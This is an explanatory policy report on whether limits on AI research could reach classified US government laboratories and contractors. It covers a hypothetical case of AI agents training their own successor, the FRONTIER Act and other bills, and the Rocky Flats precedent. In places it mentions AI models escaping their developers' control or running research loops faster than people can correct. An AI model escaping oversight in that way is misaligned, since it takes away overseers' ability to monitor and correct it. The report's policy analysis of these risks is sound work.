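# Extending limits on AI research to classified government programs: the oversight mechanisms and their records

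## What a limit on AI research is and why secret government work can escape it

A limit on AI research is a binding rule that forbids, caps, pauses or requires approval for some kind of AI research or training. Legislators write most such rules for companies. Governments also own laboratories and supercomputers, and they do some of their research in classified programs. Only people with a security clearance may know the details of these programs, or sometimes even that they exist. If a limit binds only companies, a classified program can continue the research that companies have had to stop.

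Legislators, inspectors and treaty partners have tried for decades to hold secret nuclear weapons and intelligence programs to outside rules, with mixed results. The American part of that history is the most public.

### Automated research and the ways to limit it

In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of developing AI. An agent is a model that uses software tools and carries out long tasks with little supervision. It proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the experiment on a small model, reads the result and picks the next thing to try. Many agents can do this at once. When a change works at small scale, it goes into training a larger successor model, which may be a better researcher than the model that helped make it. People who want limits worry that this loop could run faster than anyone can follow or correct.

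The simplest limit on AI research is a ban, such as the one in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), under Article I, states that sign may not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence or let others in their jurisdiction work toward it. MIRI modeled the article on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the parties are states, the ban would cover government laboratories as well as companies.

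A computing cap limits the amount of calculation that goes into a model. The same MIRI draft treaty sets thresholds of this kind in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Several laws use that figure to define a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, but they impose duties on developers who cross it rather than prohibiting them from doing so. A cap on single training runs is poorly suited to limiting automated research, because agents can run thousands of small experiments, each far below the threshold, and what they find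 may let a later model reach the same ability with fewer operations.

A pause stops work for a set time or until some condition is met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known call for one, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had no legal force, but its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one.

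Under a pre-training review, a developer must submit its plans and wait for permission before training a model. The reviews that US agencies now offer AI companies are voluntary and happen later, before release. For secret work, the closest current proposal to a pre-training review comes from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who suggests in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI through a statute modeled on the covert action statute.

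### Secret programs and the laboratories that work on them

US classification has three ordinary levels. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defined them by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read a file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a job-related reason to see it, called a need to know. Nuclear weapon design has separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act, and a new idea in that field is secret from the moment someone has it.

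A special access program limits access more tightly than its classification level normally requires. Its managers keep a list of the people they have admitted, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not put someone on it. Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs. The government acknowledges some of these programs and protects only their details, but it conceals the existence of others. For example, the Air Force began flying the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The most restricted are waived programs, which the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, so only a few committee leaders hear about them.

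Much secret research happens outside the agencies that pay for it. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories and hires contractors to run 16 of them. At the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the staff work for the company that holds the management contract, while the government owns the buildings and the supercomputers. This arrangement complicates drafting an AI law. The contractor is a company, but it spends public money on work that the government ordered, and the government may forbid it to disclose the details. A rule written for companies therefore might not clearly cover the contractor's work.

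### A hypothetical test case

Suppose a contractor-run national laboratory sets AI agents to work on a classified computing cluster. As part of a special access program, the agents design their own successor and train it with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody has publicly reported such a project.

Performing 10^26 operations would be a large but plausible undertaking. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second would take about 116 days. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, could sustain that rate at 40 percent of their rated speed, and fewer chips would be needed with newer designs.

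Agencies' public statements about their own models fall well short of this. Argonne National Laboratory has trained language models for scientific work on its Aurora supercomputer, under the name AuroraGPT. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program, through an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Its aims include training foundation models for science on federal data and building AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The program is meant to advance science in general, with AI research as only one field among many, but it brings together national laboratories, agents and large-scale training. No agency has announced a training run of 10^26 operations, but that is weak evidence about classified work, since an agency would not announce a run carried out in a special access program.

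As far as the public can see, the government relies mostly on models that companies have built for its secret work. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A limit on companies would cover those models during training, but it would not clearly cover what an agency did with them afterward, such as using them as the agents in the test case.

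### Four conditions for a limit to hold

A limit can hold in that laboratory only under four conditions:

1. The rule applies to the agency and to its contractor.
2. An overseer outside the program's chain of command learns that the program exists.
3. The overseer can understand the work and check it against the rule.
4. Someone can stop it.

Whether a limit on AI research applies to a government laboratory depends on how the law is written. American courts generally do not let people enforce a law against the federal government unless Congress has explicitly agreed to it, which lawyers call a waiver of sovereign immunity. A law's definitions can also exclude the laboratory, so whether a bill such as the FRONTIER Act covers it depends on whom the drafters counted as a developer.

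Even when a rule clearly applies to a secret program, an inspector with broad legal powers cannot ask for the program's files without knowing that it exists. Cleared overseers are therefore important. These are people or bodies outside the chain of command who hold the clearances needed to examine a program. For a special access program, they must also be admitted to that particular program, and the officials who control the access list may be the ones whose work is in question.

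An overseer who gains access must then establish facts, such as whether a run passed 10^26 operations and whether AI agents were doing the research or assisting people who did it. Chip logs and power records can support a numerical answer to the first question. The second is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it is in code, experiment records and the agents' own written reasoning.

A committee briefed on a project may not have the power to stop it, and may have no way to act on the briefing before the next budget. Timing matters more for AI research than it did for most weapons programs, which took years. A training run of 116 days can start and finish between two annual reports, and an agent's experiment may take an afternoon.

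### The double black box

Checking is the condition that AI makes hardest to meet. Deeks explains why in Just Security, where she calls the problem a "double black box." The first box is national security decision-making. Classification hides it, congressional committees are short of staff and expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. The second is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally cannot see how it arrived at its output. When an agency uses an AI system in a secret program, outsiders cannot see the decision and insiders cannot fully explain it.

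AI adds a second task to each ordinary task of oversight. To decide whether a program is lawful, an overseer must find out what it did and whether using a particular AI tool complied with the law. To judge whether a policy was wise, the overseer needs the facts behind it and some measure of how good the AI's predictions were. Blame is harder to assign when an algorithm made a serious error. Officials could already avoid defending a decision because it was classified, and now they can also point to a system that nobody can interpret. Deeks bases the argument on ordinary failings such as groupthink and carelessness, which secrecy can make worse, and does not assume bad faith.

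Deeks is writing about AI that aids decisions and operations, such as software that searches drone footage for possible targets or tools that act in cyberspace. Automated research adds a difficulty because, as in the test case, the opaque system also does the research. An inspector in a weapons laboratory can ask a designer why the team chose one approach over another. If AI agents made the choice, the staff may know only what the agents wrote down. The overseer also has to assess the agents' successor, which is a second opaque system.

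The test case also weakens one of Deeks's remedies. Besides Congress, courts, inspectors general and whistleblowers, Deeks looks to outsiders that have something the government needs, such as foreign allies and technology companies. A company that supplies a model knows a lot about it and can bargain over its use. Once a laboratory can train its own successor to that model, it needs less from the company, and the company learns less. Chip makers would still have some leverage because the laboratory has to buy the hardware for its cluster.

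### The US position in late 2026

None of the Trump administration's public measures on advanced AI between June and October 2026 limits the research that government laboratories may do. Most deal with companies, and the one that deals directly with national security agencies encourages those agencies to build more.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section explicitly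 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The test is based on what a finished or nearly finished model can do in cyberspace. The text does not address how much computing went into the model or how much of the research AI systems did. No clause requires a government laboratory to submit its own models. One general provision preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and another denies outsiders any enforceable right against the government, so nobody could use the order to sue the laboratory in the test case. Three months later, the arrangement for companies was itself partly secret. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework.

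Three days after the June order, Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the government itself. Under the memorandum, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for computing access, which should include new high-security AI facilities. The energy secretary is to use the Genesis Mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security. Together, these provisions permit most of what the test case requires and are meant to supply the rest.

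The memorandum does prohibit national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as lip service. The prohibitions concern what the AI is for, so a laboratory could obey all of them and still train a model of any size.

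The memorandum's closest provision to a research limit requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor the system's operation and correct it. A successor model that its makers could not monitor would fail that standard. But the requirement applies to systems that agencies adopt, and it neither caps training nor requires approval before a training run begins. Agency heads and commanders answer for compliance, and White House officials review the testing methods, so oversight stays within the executive branch. The same passage also removes a possible outside check by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their people depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

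Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, covering sensitive national security issues and due within 90 days, by September 3. The annex could contain a limit on research or an exemption from one, and people without the clearance to read it cannot tell which.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six AI companies on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.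 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Government agencies made no matching promise. An agency has no board of directors to receive reports on its controls, and an auditor without the right clearances could not enter the laboratory in the test case.

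On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A body with these members could probably find out about a secret AI program more easily than any outside inspector. But it is not independent of such programs, because Clayton heads the intelligence community, Michael is a senior official of the department that runs most special access programs, and the Force's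 declared task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump did not specify the Force's powers at the launch (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), which left open whether it could order a laboratory to stop a training run.

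## Which AI laws and bills cover a government developer

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union would limit research at a laboratory like the one in the test case, and no bill in Congress clearly would. The way these laws and bills define a developer, a model or a risk can exclude government work. Any federal bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

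### The FRONTIER Act and federal agencies

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists five other sponsors from both parties. The bill mostly requires developers to assess and disclose the risks of their models. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce halt a model's development in an emergency, but the bill doesn't cap training or ban any kind of research.

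The duties fall on a "frontier developer," an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The bill does not define "entity." The Department of Energy is an entity in ordinary English, and it buys chips and equipment across state lines, so the definition could cover it. But American courts tend to presume that general words in a statute do not include the government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could challenge a patent through certain proceedings. Courts have applied this presumption mostly to the word "person," so it is less certain that they would apply it to "entity."

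Other parts of the bill would help an agency argue that it is exempt. Section 8 refers to "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States," so the drafters could have named the government in the definition of a developer, but they did not. Some duties also make sense only for companies, such as identifying everyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer.

The model must also qualify as a frontier model. Its training must pass 10^26 operations, and someone must have made it available or used it "in interstate or foreign commerce." The test-case model runs on one classified cluster and may never leave the building. The Supreme Court reads "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce," as it explained in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), so a court could find that the model doesn't qualify even though its training passed the threshold.

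The bill then sorts developers by size, and a larger developer also has all the duties of a smaller one.

| Tier | Test, counting affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or started to train a frontier model | Publish a report when deploying a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; register before developing a model; send in summaries, normally every three months, of risks from internal use |
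| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, who sees unredacted records and reports at least every six months |

An agency is funded mostly by appropriations, which are not revenue in the ordinary sense, so even if a court treated it as a frontier developer, it might stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. If it kept its model to itself, it would also avoid most of that tier's reporting, because a developer has to publish its report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available in commerce to a third party. The agency would still have to report safety incidents.

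### The contractor that runs the laboratory

The contractor is easier to cover because it is a company, it does business across state lines, and its employees would start the training run. It could not argue that the word "entity" excludes the government, but to be covered it would still have to be using the model "in commerce."

The contractor's size is harder to determine. The three weapons laboratories each spend billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it government money. If the payments that cover a laboratory's costs count as the contractor's revenue, that revenue easily exceeds $50 million, but the bill does not specify whether they count. A corporate parent's revenue and spending may also count. Honeywell, for instance, owns the company that runs Sandia. However, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary," so a direct parent could argue that it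 is not an affiliate.

The spending test is more likely to keep the contractor in the lowest tier. The run in the test case would use 25,000 chips for 116 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, well below the $1 billion threshold for a large developer. Buying the cluster would cost much more, but the government owns the supercomputers at these laboratories, so the purchase might not count as the contractor's spending. In that tier, the contractor could train a frontier model without a published framework, an auditor or a registration.

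### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

Most of the FRONTIER Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk," which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by providing help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon when that help is not publicly available, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government."

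Some exclusion of this kind is understandable. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and any AI model that helped with that work would give assistance that is not publicly available. Without an exception, a civilian regulator could treat the laboratory's ordinary work, or a company's supply of the model, as a catastrophic risk.

But the exclusion covers much more than weapons design. It also covers the risk that a model trained at the laboratory will escape control, as long as no other law forbids the training. No federal law now forbids a training run because of its size or because AI agents do the research. The exclusion therefore covers almost any project that an agency has the authority and money to carry out.

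The bill leaves open whether a contractor's work is an activity of the federal government. The contractor would probably cite *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor was not liable for work that the government had validly authorized and directed. But in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Court refused to extend the government's immunity to a Navy contractor that had allegedly broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions. A laboratory contractor that followed the government's orders would be in a stronger position than the Navy contractor was.

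The exclusion leaves one duty in place, which is to report certain safety incidents. The bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident," and two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights (its trained internal numbers) and loss of control of a model, do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If the contractor counts as a frontier developer and loses control of agents on the classified cluster, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

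### Reports about secret work

The FRONTIER Act's several national security clauses are mostly about keeping information from the public. A developer may redact its reports to protect national security if it describes and justifies the redactions. It may also delay publishing a report on a model deployed under a security-related confidentiality agreement. A company that puts a model on a classified military network could use that clause. In both cases, a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, receives the full text.

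These clauses work only if the developer is free to show its work to the Commerce Department, and a contractor in a special access program is not. The under secretary would have to be on the program's access list, and the bill doesn't put the under secretary on it or require the program's managers to do so. Unless the agency granted access, the contractor would have to either leave an incident unreported or break the program's security rules.

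Auditors and verifiers would face the same difficulty because the bill gives them no route to security clearances. A literal right to unredacted records would therefore be of little use in a secret program. A large developer may cite national security to require its annual auditor to work on site or to restrict the auditor's note-taking. The matching clause for verifiers of very large developers allows restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

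### Emergency orders

Section 8 is the closest the bill comes to a research limit. It lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can therefore apply to a model before release and to AI agents that a developer uses only for its own research. A provisional order normally lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of the risk, lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding. Violators face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators face up to 10 years in prison.

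An order also applies to modified versions of the model, and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations, unless the secretary decides otherwise. This is useful for automated research, because a developer could not avoid the order by training a new model on the suspended model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other persons who knowingly act in concert with them. If the secretary suspended a company's model and a government laboratory already had a copy, the laboratory could argue that it was neither a "person" nor acting in concert with the company.

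Section 8's exclusivity clause also bars every federal department and official, "including the President," from using any other means to restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue an official who tried. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes the clause as applying to any federal actor.

For companies, the clause prevents several agencies from each imposing their own bans. Its effect on a government laboratory depends on the exclusion for lawful federal activity. If the exclusion covers the contractor's work, that work cannot present a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so the commerce secretary cannot stop it, but the energy secretary still can. If the exclusion does not cover the work and the contractor is a frontier developer, the commerce secretary can stop it, but the energy secretary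 can no longer do so on the ground of catastrophic risk. The energy secretary, whose department owns the laboratory, would have to find another reason, such as cost, or persuade the commerce secretary, who may not know that the program exists. A president would have a strong constitutional objection to such a limit on running the executive branch, and a court might interpret the clause narrowly to avoid the constitutional question.

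The secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The orders go to the Senate commerce committee, the House energy and commerce committee, and both judiciary committees. The intelligence and armed services committees, which oversee most secret programs, are not on the list.

### State laws

The House sponsors took their exclusion almost word for word from *California SB 53* (2025), the first state law on frontier models. That law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same exclusion.

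California's legislators added the federal exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists it among changes made after the committee first approved the bill 10 to 0. The changes were meant to answer opponents. Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not identify who wanted the exclusion. The opponents it named were business and technology groups, whose members could benefit because the exclusion also covers risks from the government's lawful use of their models.

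SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained a frontier model. "Person" fits a federal agency even less well than "entity" does. The law's duties are also mild, since developers must publish information and report incidents but do not need permission to train a model.

A state may regulate a federal agency's operations only if Congress has clearly consented, usually by waiving immunity in a federal statute, so stronger wording would not have brought federal agencies under the state's control. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court used that principle to stop Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States. Courts later applied the same reasoning to state regulation.

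Federal contractors have less protection from state law than federal agencies do. A state can generally apply its ordinary laws to contractors, but it may not discriminate against the federal government or take control of federal work. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington law that made it easier for certain workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. The law put a special burden on the federal government because it covered people who worked for federal contractors but not comparable workers elsewhere in the state. The same year, in *GEO Group v. Newsom*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centers because it would have let the state override a federal decision about how to detain people.

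Lawrence Livermore is in California. If the state barred the lab's contractor from training a model that the Energy Department had ordered, the contractor could raise the objection that succeeded in *GEO Group*. A reporting duty that applied equally to every developer would have a better chance in court, although federal secrecy law would still limit what the contractor could report.

The FRONTIER Act would remove even that possibility. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The section defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, regardless of how much computing is involved or whether anyone uses the model in commerce. A laboratory contractor could therefore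 fall outside the bill's federal duties and still be exempt from the state ones.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a "public authority, agency or other body" in its definition of a provider, so a health ministry that develops an AI system has duties under the act just as a company does.

Article 2(3) then excludes from the act AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization is involved. A private contractor doing exclusively military work is therefore exempt, as is the ministry that hired it. The American exclusion leaves open whether contractors are exempt. The legislators based the EU exclusion partly on the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's AI convention makes similar allowances.

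The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the act's explanatory recitals, the act still covers a military system that someone later uses for civilian work, as well as a system that its provider offers for both military and civilian purposes, such as a general-purpose model sold to both an army and banks.

If the test-case laboratory were in Europe and its sponsor kept the model secret and purely military, that question would not arise. The laboratory could also rely on the EU act's separate exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The act mostly regulates products and their use, so even a civilian laboratory has considerable freedom while it is experimenting.

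### The Sanders-Casar superintelligence ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a true limit on research. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, they state that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. They define it to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

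The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the run in the test case would be well over the bill's limit. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

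Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to modify their own functions. Depending on how the department interpreted that phrase, the ban could cover some automated AI research that uses far fewer than 10^25 operations.

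"No person or entity" has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act's definition, although it sounds comprehensive. The summary does not mention federal agencies, and its penalties suggest that the sponsors were thinking about companies. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and entities would face the "corporate death penalty," which cannot apply to the Department of Energy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 announcement from Sen. Sanders' office, is about "Big Tech" and cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A court that saw only those words could easily decide that Congress had not meant to stop a government program. The prison terms might still worry a contractor's employees, because "person" clearly covers them.

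Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Congress addressed government developers of those weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids any "person" to develop or make one. The act defines "person" to include government agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Energy Department has since inherited. The Army therefore cannot start its own bomb program without authority under the act. But a separate section authorizes the Energy Department to develop and make nuclear weapons, so the ban does not apply to the department's weapons program.

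The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance in the current Congress. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley uses narrower language. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), "no person" may deploy an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without taking part in a testing program. A laboratory that only trained a model and used it internally would probably fall outside the rule, even if it counted as a person. The Energy Department would run the program, although it owns many of the laboratories most likely to train such models for the government.

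### Bills that bind the Defense Department

Two other Senate bills name a government agency, so they would clearly apply to it. They address how the military uses AI and would place almost no limits on its development of more powerful models.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the simpler of the two, would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or operate lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act*. In the same document, her office urges the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A laboratory could train a model of any size without violating these prohibitions.

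U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) covers the department's management of AI in more detail. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each high-consequence application before its "operational deployment." The department would normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of application. But operational deployment does not include testing, training, evaluation or experimentation in a controlled environment, so a research run on a classified cluster would need neither the approval nor the notice.

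S. 4656 would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report certain worrying behavior, including "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems," within seven days of discovering it. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Contractors would have to report only behavior they had not already disclosed to the department. If the department had ordered the automated research, it would already know about it, and the contractor would have nothing to report. The bill applies only to the Defense Department, so it would also not cover an Energy Department laboratory working for its own agency.

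The most useful part of S. 4656 for drafting a research limit is its ban on autonomous weapons. The department "may not" develop, procure, field or employ an autonomous weapon system, apart from listed exceptions such as certain defenses against incoming attacks. Because the ban covers development, it applies before a weapon is finished. For a system outside the exceptions, the secretary of defense could submit an authorization request with a classified annex, but could field the system only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming it and its mission. The authorization would expire after three years. This procedure would suit a secret program badly, because Congress would have to name, in a public resolution, a system whose existence the department wanted to hide.

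### Wording that would close the gaps

A limit meant for government laboratories should name them in its main prohibition. A drafter could combine the direct language of S. 4656 with a computing threshold: "No department or agency may train, or pay another to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 operations, except as this Act authorizes." The words "or pay another to train" would cover laboratory contractors. A ban on automated research would need its own clause, because small experiments would stay below the threshold.

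Congress uses the commerce language when it regulates private business under its constitutional power over interstate commerce. To cover a government developer, it can instead rely on its control of federal agencies' funding and legal authority, and on its power to make rules for the armed forces.

The FRONTIER Act would need more specific repairs:

| Gap | Replacement or additional wording |
|---|---|
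| "Entity" may leave out agencies | "'Entity' includes any department, agency or instrumentality of the United States, and any contractor operating a laboratory for one." |
| A model kept inside a laboratory may not be "in commerce" | "This Act applies to a federal entity's model whether or not anyone uses it in commerce or outside that entity." |
| Agencies have no ordinary revenue, and the government pays for a contractor's computers | "For a federal entity, the revenue test does not apply, and spending includes appropriated funds and equipment that the government provides." |
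| The exclusion covers all lawful federal activity | "The exclusion covers lawful military and intelligence operations and authorized weapons design. It does not cover training a frontier model or using AI to develop one." |
| The exclusivity clause may stop an agency from halting its own contractor | "Nothing in this section limits the power of the President or an agency head to stop work done by or for an agency." |
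| The Commerce Department and its committees may not have access to a secret program | "This Act applies to special access and controlled access programs. Each agency shall give a designated cleared official access to them, and shall send notices of orders affecting them to the intelligence and armed services committees." |

An agency could still resist fines or a lawsuit unless Congress also explicitly waived the agency's immunity, and the president could exempt particular sites from the rule.

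## How US weapons plants were brought under outside law

Nuclear weapons plants are the closest American precedent for the laboratory in the test case. The government owned them, contractors ran them in secret, and for decades the agency that needed their output also wrote and enforced their safety rules. Outside regulators gained power over the plants slowly. The main step came in 1992, when Congress waived the government's immunity from penalties under the hazardous waste law. The president can still exempt a site.

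### The Atomic Energy Commission and the 1974 split

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb program from the Army. The commission owned the weapons plants, controlled their secrets and set the safety rules for its own contractors. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw it. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and put the commission in charge of licensing them, while also expecting it to promote nuclear power. The commission did not need licenses for its own plants.

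Critics argued that an agency promoting reactors could not judge their safety fairly. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing commercial reactors in 1975. The weapons plants and laboratories went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Section 202 of the act gave the NRC authority over a few government facilities, including some demonstration reactors and some storage sites for high-level waste, but not over the weapons plants. The department continued to regulate its own reactors, which it has used for research and weapons work (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

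The practical argument for leaving the weapons plants out was that NRC licensing relies on public filings and hearings, which are hard to combine with secret designs. But leaving them out meant that the conflict of interest Congress had ended in civilian nuclear power continued in weapons production.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from the early 1950s. The Energy Department and its predecessor argued that national security exempted the plant from environmental laws, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, an online history. Production continued even after December 1988, when the department listed 32 new safety problems and concluded that groundwater contamination at Rocky Flats was the worst environmental hazard at any of its sites, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

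On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the Rocky Flats plant. *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that they got in by pretending to have come about an eco-terrorism threat, and that the ventilation systems contained 62 pounds of plutonium. The agents seized 135 boxes of records at the plant, and investigators took another 49 from Department of Energy offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. Production stopped that December, according to the department's *Rocky Flats Site, Colorado* (2021).

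The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in March 1992 to crimes under hazardous waste and water laws and paid an $18.5 million fine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports that congressional investigators found the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from the plant between 1987 and 1989, while it was polluting illegally. The cleanup took ten years and cost $7 billion, according to News From The States, so the fine equaled less than 0.3 percent of that cost.

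Prosecutors charged no individuals, though the grand jury wanted to go further. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused the Energy Department, its contractors and many of their employees of running a continuing criminal enterprise. A grand jury can accuse an agency in a report, but prosecutors decide whether to sign an indictment, and they work for the same executive branch as the agency.

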